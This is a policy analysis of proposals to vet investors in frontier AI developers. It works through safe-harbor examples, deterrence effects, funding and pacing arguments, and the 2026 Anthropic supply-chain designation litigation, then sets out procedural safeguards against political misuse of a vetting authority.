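These examples apply the example rule with two versions of the safe harbor. The narrow version exempts any stake with less than 10% of the votes and none of the listed rights. The broad version also requires that the investor's contracts make up less than 10% of the developer's costs.

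| Investor | Narrow safe harbor | Broad safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with 14% in non-voting shares and a large computing contract | Exempt | Needs approval |
| State fund with 2% whose government also hosts data centers | Exempt | Depends on whether the authority combines the fund and the host |
| Special-purpose vehicle with hidden investors | Exempt on paper | Can't be settled until someone identifies the investors |

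#### The supplier

Suppose a cloud company owns 14% of a developer with Anthropic's share structure, supplies computing that accounts for a quarter of the developer's costs, and wants to invest another $10 billion. The cloud company has no votes and learns technical details through its supply contract. As worded, the example rule covers only information that comes with the stake, so the narrow safe harbor would allow the investment.

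Under the broad version, the company would have to apply. An authority would most likely approve the application on conditions, perhaps that staff who see the developer's technical data can't work on the company's own models and that supplies continue during a dispute. If the company refused those terms, the developer would lose $10 billion, but the company would keep its 14% stake and its contract.

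A later sale of the stake needs as much attention as the purchase. A single unaffiliated buyer of the whole 14% would receive about 1.83 billion voting shares, or 19.9% of Class A. The buyer would then hold 9.9% of the general vote, just below the example rule's threshold, or 19.9% if the founder share lapsed. Counting each class separately would bring this buyer under the rule without affecting the supplier's own investment.

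#### The state fund

A state fund's 2% of OpenAI would be worth $25 billion at the November valuation. If the fund got no board seat and no technical information, the stake would be exempt under the narrow version and outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. American law requires some government-backed investors to file with CFIUS, but generally only when they take at least 25% of the votes.

The fund's government may have much more influence by hosting the developer's data centers, since it controls the permits and the power supply. The fund and the data-center company could be separate firms with the same state owner. The broad version would cover the fund only if the authority treated them as one investor, as the FDIC does with companies under common control.

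If the authority did so and the fund withdrew, the developer would lose up to $25 billion and the government would keep its influence over the data centers. Export controls on advanced chips give American officials a more direct way to set conditions on the site. The exemption therefore gives up little in this case, unless the same negotiation covers both the investment and the site. OpenAI's autumn talks with Emirati investors reportedly covered both money and computing capacity, and an authority that reviewed only the shares would miss the terms on computing capacity.

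#### The hidden investors

The size of the stakes is not the worry with special-purpose vehicles, because each typically owns far too little of a developer to reach the threshold, and nobody could buy 10% of OpenAI through a series of them unnoticed.

But the safe harbor depends on facts about the people behind the vehicle. If an authority doesn't know who they are, it can't tell whether the vehicle belongs to a supplier or whether its backers are acting together with other shareholders. During Anthropic's listing, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, some investors were also offering parts of their share allocations to other buyers, so the person named on an order may not be the one who bears the risk.

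Legislators could adapt the CFIUS exemption for funds. The manager would confidentially name any backer who can direct the votes, see technical information or replace the manager, and certify that no other backer can. Ordinary investors in the vehicle could then stay anonymous and keep their money in. A manager whose vehicle bought its shares through another vehicle might be unable to certify this, and would have to trace the owners, apply for approval or sell the shares.

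## Whether deterring some investors would be a benefit

The last premise of the funding objection is that losing investors would be harmful, but that depends on which investors leave and why. Few people would fault a vetting rule if a money launderer's front company abandoned a $5 billion purchase of a developer's shares rather than reveal its owners. Few would see a benefit, however, if a teachers' pension fund dropped the same purchase because of the paperwork.

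### Unfit owners and everyone else

Vetting can cause selective deterrence, which turns away owners who would fail a fit-and-proper test, or general deterrence, which makes capital from all investors more expensive or scarcer. Most rules cause some of both, in very different proportions.

| Rule | Effect on unfit owners | Effect on fit owners |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only at 25% of votes | Small | Almost none |
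| The example rule | Stops those who want votes, seats or technical information | Some delay and paperwork |
| Every shareholder must name its beneficial owners | Large | Large, above all for confidential funds |
| No owner may have other lines of business | Haphazard | Very large |

A 25% vetting threshold would hardly burden fit investors, but an unfit one could hold 24% and appoint directors without being vetted. Requiring every shareholder to name its owners would expose the people behind special-purpose vehicles, but it would drive away many harmless investors too. A ban on other lines of business would do badly both at keeping out unfit investors and at admitting fit ones, because it would exclude Amazon and Google whether or not they are suitable owners.

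Some general deterrence may be worth accepting to achieve selective deterrence. On the earlier assumptions, a six-month review would have cost Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank about $2.3 billion, a little over 2% of the $110 billion they pledged to OpenAI in March. If a hostile owner would do $500 billion of damage, vetting would make up for that cost by cutting the chance of such an owner by about half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but a legislator could think a hostile owner quite unlikely and still support vetting.

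### Keeping control from a hostile state or a magnate

A hostile state with influence over a developer might obtain unreleased models or learn how to defeat their safeguards. A single wealthy investor might use a developer's products to advance his own political or business interests. Supporters of vetting can fairly say that the rule is meant to keep such investors' money out.

At 2026 valuations, neither could win control simply by buying shares, since 10% of OpenAI cost about $125 billion in November. Buying a small stake with a board seat, or waiting for a crash, would be a much cheaper route to influence. If OpenAI's valuation fell by 90%, the same 10% would cost $12.5 billion, which many governments and the richest individuals could afford. The developer would also be desperate for cash and inclined to accept a bad owner. Vetting is therefore most useful after a crash, which is also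 when losing a buyer would hurt developers most.

Vetting would add less protection against foreign buyers, because CFIUS can already block a hostile state from buying control or a board seat. It would add most against domestic buyers, who face no general test of fitness. A wealthy domestic buyer would still have to find someone willing to sell the votes, which is hard at Anthropic while its founders control most of them.

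A developer loses little by turning away an unfit buyer when others are waiting. Anthropic lost nothing when it ruled out Saudi buyers for the FTX stake in 2024.

### Investors who won't say where their money came from

An honest investor can usually reassure an examiner by showing its source of funds, so refusing to show it is some evidence against an investor. That evidence is weaker the more often honest investors also refuse.

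Suppose 1,000 investors apply and 50 of them are unfit. If 60% of the unfit investors refuse to disclose their source of funds, that makes 30 refusals. If 10% of the other 950 also refuse, that makes another 95. The chance that a refuser is unfit is then

30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

That is almost five times the 5% average, but three out of four refusers have done nothing wrong. They may have promised their own backers confidentiality, or may fear that their home government would punish their relatives.

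Keeping the process confidential would make an investor's refusal to be vetted stronger evidence that the investor is unfit. If strict secrecy cut refusals among fit investors from 10% to 2%, only 19 of them would refuse, and the chance that a refuser was unfit would rise to 61%. The percentages are illustrative, but the result holds whenever secrecy reassures fit investors more than unfit ones. CFIUS already works under a confidentiality rule. The drawback is that outsiders can't check how thoroughly the authority investigated.

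### Whether dearer equity would slow the race

Some people might also welcome deterring investors in general, especially those who share the view of Dario Amodei and other chief executives that AI development should slow down. Developers need money to buy computing power, so raising less money might slow them down.

A higher cost of equity would not slow training by itself, because the developer could raise the same cash by selling more shares. Training would slow only if some funding did not come through and nothing replaced it. OpenAI is the best test, since it may need up to $180 billion more from outside by 2030. It plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year.

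| Assumption | Money lost | Equivalent computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% of the $180B never arrives, as in CFIUS reviews in 2025 | $10B | About 3 weeks |
| 25% never arrives | $45B | About 3 months |
| 25% never arrives, and lenders hold back an equal sum | $90B | About 6 months |

The third row allows for the fact that lenders want shareholders to absorb losses before they do. Even so, losing far more investment than the evidence suggests would delay OpenAI by about half a year, and only if it found no substitute.

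If vetting deterred some investors, OpenAI would look for a replacement for their money. It could sell shares to exempt investors, lease more chips, or ask suppliers to accept notes instead of rent, as Broadcom has agreed to do for Anthropic. At the 9% interest on those notes, $45 billion would grow to about $70 billion in five years. Shareholders can wait for a return, but debt has to be repaid on schedule. A developer that replaced equity with debt would therefore be under more pressure to release products quickly and would find it harder to pause a training run over a safety concern, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of pacing want.

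Google and Meta, which fund their AI work mostly from earnings, would not slow down. If OpenAI fell three months behind for lack of cash, it might cut corners to catch up. The executives who endorsed pacing were discussing a slowdown across the industry, which a funding shortage at one or two firms would not produce.

Direct limits would be a better way to pace AI development. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a possible stage of regulation in which the US government would get access to frontier training runs and could restrict some deployments. Such limits could apply to Google as easily as to OpenAI. Pacing is a poor reason for ownership vetting, though supporters of vetting can still rely on their other reasons.

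### Fewer independent developers

Opponents of vetting can argue that raising the cost of outside capital favors firms that don't need it. If vetting weakened OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta would gain, and the public would have fewer developers to choose from.

The likely cost of vetting is too small to have this effect on a firm of OpenAI's size. If OpenAI raised the whole $180 billion from vetted investors and they passed a 2.3% cost on to the company, its owners would lose about $4 billion. That is about 0.5% of what the company plans to spend on computing and infrastructure through 2030.

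Losing a whole funding round would be different. If Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had all stayed out in March, OpenAI might have had to sell itself to a larger company. A cloud firm would easily pass most of a fit-and-proper test, so an authority could in principle deter the investors who kept a developer independent and then approve a cloud firm's purchase of it. Antitrust officials could object, but they might also conclude that the developer would otherwise go bankrupt.

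Vetting threatens new entrants more than it threatens OpenAI, because it is proportionally most expensive for small venture investments that come with a board seat. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rule only to developers whose models exceed a set level of capability or of computing power used in training. They could also give small investors a short form and a faster decision.

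Independence depends on who controls each firm as well as on the number of firms. A developer is not very independent if its main supplier can veto its decisions, and an authority could let the supplier invest but refuse it a veto. Vetting could therefore leave developers with slightly less money but more independence from their suppliers. That would depend on how strictly the authority treated conflicts of interest, which a country worried about concentration should probably make the main part of its test.

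### Capital that goes abroad

Investors who dislike vetting might put their money into developers in countries without it. This argument works for industries in which a similar company exists elsewhere, since somebody put off buying 10% of an American shipping line can buy 10% of a foreign one.

Investors in frontier AI have few such substitutes. Most of the leading developers are American, and the main alternatives are Chinese. The Cairo Review lists the tools Beijing uses to steer its private firms, including cybersecurity reviews, model registration, control over computing and administrative guidance. An investor trying to avoid official discretion would gain little by moving money to China. The UK and every EU country also screen foreign purchases.

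The Cairo Review warns that each time Washington increases its power over American models, it makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear sudden intervention. That argument concerns customers, but investors could be affected too. If foreign buyers came to think that American officials chose the owners of American laboratories, those laboratories might lose sales abroad and then be worth less to shareholders.

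A developer could also move its headquarters. A rule that applied to any company selling frontier models in the United States would remove most of the advantage of leaving, though the U.S. government would struggle to enforce it against a foreign company's foreign shareholders. A slow or arbitrary rule would probably drive some capital abroad, but there is little reason to expect a predictable 60-day review to drive away much.

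### The supply-chain dispute

Political misuse is a more serious worry, because a government that can refuse a developer's investors can punish a company it dislikes and reward one it favors. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how this might happen, although it concerned customers rather than shareholders.

The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow use of its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk, or declare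 it essential to national security and compel it to supply its models.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label about an hour later. He also ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

That order came closer to controlling Anthropic's investors than anything else in the dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between that business and commercial activity with Anthropic, which arguably includes buying its shares. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the order, and its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant it as written.

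Anthropic heard from more than 100 worried business customers and from worried investors. It estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It sued on March 9, and Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26.

The department had used two statutes for the formal designation, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

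| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No sign that officials considered any | The department showed that none would do |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to make the action unlawful | Harmless error |
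| Outcome | Designation blocked | Designation upheld |

The appeals court accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't access the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). One of the three judges dissented and, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

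On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

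The administration has defenders on the merits, including Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The Pentagon has good reason to want dependable suppliers, but that can't explain Hegseth's ban on companies doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government did not defend.

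#### What the dispute suggests about investors

Official hostility toward a developer evidently does not always cut off its funding. The appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, so that designation was in force when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. It was still in force when the company listed in November, and orders far exceeded the shares available.

The comparison with vetting is imperfect, because the surviving designation affects only work for the Department of War. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from elsewhere, so an investor could tolerate the loss. That revenue would not reassure an investor whose own purchase officials could refuse. Anthropic could also be defiant in 2026 because money was plentiful. A developer with three months' cash would be in a much weaker position.

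The power to vet owners could influence developers even if the government never refused an investor. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. A chief executive about to close a funding round might likewise avoid criticizing a government policy, and an annual report on approvals would not show this.

Favoritism would be harder still to detect or challenge. An authority could clear one developer's investors in 20 days and a rival's in 170, and still meet a legal deadline in both cases. The rival would have trouble proving bias from a handful of decisions.

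### Safeguards on the authority

Supporters of vetting can answer that a statute need not give officials this much freedom. Bank law provides for published criteria, time limits, written reasons and hearings. The supply-chain dispute is a useful test of such safeguards because the government failed to follow several that applied to it.

The two supply-chain statutes are similar, but the difference between "adversary" and "any person" was a major factor in how the cases were decided. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the broader reading could let the government use a tool for excluding hostile suppliers against American firms whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. A vetting law could avoid this problem by basing decisions on listed facts about the investor, such as fraud convictions, sanctions, unexplained funds or insolvency.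 It could also forbid the authority to consider the developer's public statements, its products or its dealings with the government.

Conflicts of interest would be the easiest part of vetting to abuse, since almost every supplier has one. An official who wanted to punish a developer could find a conflict at its cloud provider and overlook the same conflict at a rival's provider. Numerical limits, like those the Federal Reserve uses for business ties between banks and their investors, would make this kind of selective enforcement harder.

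The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no chance to answer before the government acted. The department's case rested on a four-page memo dated March 2, after the president's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped pressing the point after Anthropic showed in court that it has no access to the model once the department deploys it, which an official could have learned by writing to the company first.

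Judge Lin cited *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, in which the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that an investor facing a forced sale was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. So a federal appeals court has already applied this protection to an investment review.

The right to notice is worth much less if violating it has no consequence. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the department had skipped mandatory steps, but it let the designation stand. The same court found procedural errors in an August case about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of military companies, but left the listing in place while officials reconsidered. An investor could win a case like that and still be unable to buy the shares. A vetting law should make a refusal void if the authority skipped notice or gave no reasons.

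**Deadlines and court review.** Judge Lin gave Anthropic temporary relief in 17 days, but her final decision came 171 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, and the rehearing request was still pending in late November. Few funding rounds can wait that long. When the D.C. Circuit refused quick relief in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges might see one investor's delayed purchase the same way.

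Approving purchases automatically when the deadline passes, as American bank law does, would protect investors better than letting them sue over delay. It would also let an unfit buyer through whenever the authority was too short of staff to decide in time, so Congress would have to fund the authority properly. Courts would still need to review refusals. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Congress could tell courts not to do this in ownership cases, and could put the burden of proof on the authority.

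A vetting authority should have no part in buying AI systems. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from Anthropic, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with the company. On March 4, two days after his memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

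The vetting body should also not answer to a shareholder. According to the Cairo Review, the Trump administration took a stake in the chip maker Intel, and the president has shown interest in public stakes in AI laboratories. If the government owned part of OpenAI and also vetted its investors, it would be judging its fellow shareholders. A commission whose members serve fixed, staggered terms would be safer, though less so if the president could dismiss them at will.

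None of this would stop an administration from using another law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. The Cairo Review also lists export controls, security classification and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, among the tools already available. The government therefore already has political leverage over laboratories, and vetting would extend it to domestic investment.

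The safeguards would make misuse harder to commit and easier to prove. People who raise the funding objection would be right that a law without these safeguards was dangerous, though more because of what it would let officials do to a critic than because of any loss of capital.

### Founders who never apply

A rule that applies only to new purchases leaves the most powerful owners unvetted. Anthropic's seven founders control just over half of the general vote through a share they already hold. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares he already holds, which carry extra votes. The example rule would require a fund that wanted one board seat to prove its integrity to an official, but would not require the same of a founder who already had a majority of votes.

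The gap also protects founders from challengers. Anyone who tried to build a rival block of votes would have to pass a test and wait for approval, and the founder could use the delay to organize a defense. Banks have less of this problem because they need a charter to open, and supervisors examine the organizers when they apply. AI developers go through no equivalent review, although Representative Jayapal's charter framework could create one.

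Congress could close the gap by giving existing holders above the threshold a year to apply. This would put almost no funding at risk, because founders do not supply the new cash. Investors might welcome it, since they depend more on the founders' conduct than on each other's.

Deciding what to do with a founder who failed vetting would be much harder. A forced sale would put a controlling block of shares on the market at a low price, and the buyer might be worse than the founder. Suspending the founder's votes would avoid a sale but would immediately shift control to the other shareholders.

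The political danger would also be greatest here. In February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused Amodei of duplicity. If the administration had had the power to vet existing owners, it might have gone after Amodei's votes as well as his company's contracts.

Narrower grounds and a different procedure for acting against incumbents would reduce the risk. The authority could be limited to serious matters, such as a fraud conviction or proven control by a foreign state. It could also be required to persuade a court first, with the founder keeping the votes until the judge ruled. New investors would still apply to the authority in the ordinary way, since losing an opportunity to invest is less serious than losing a company.
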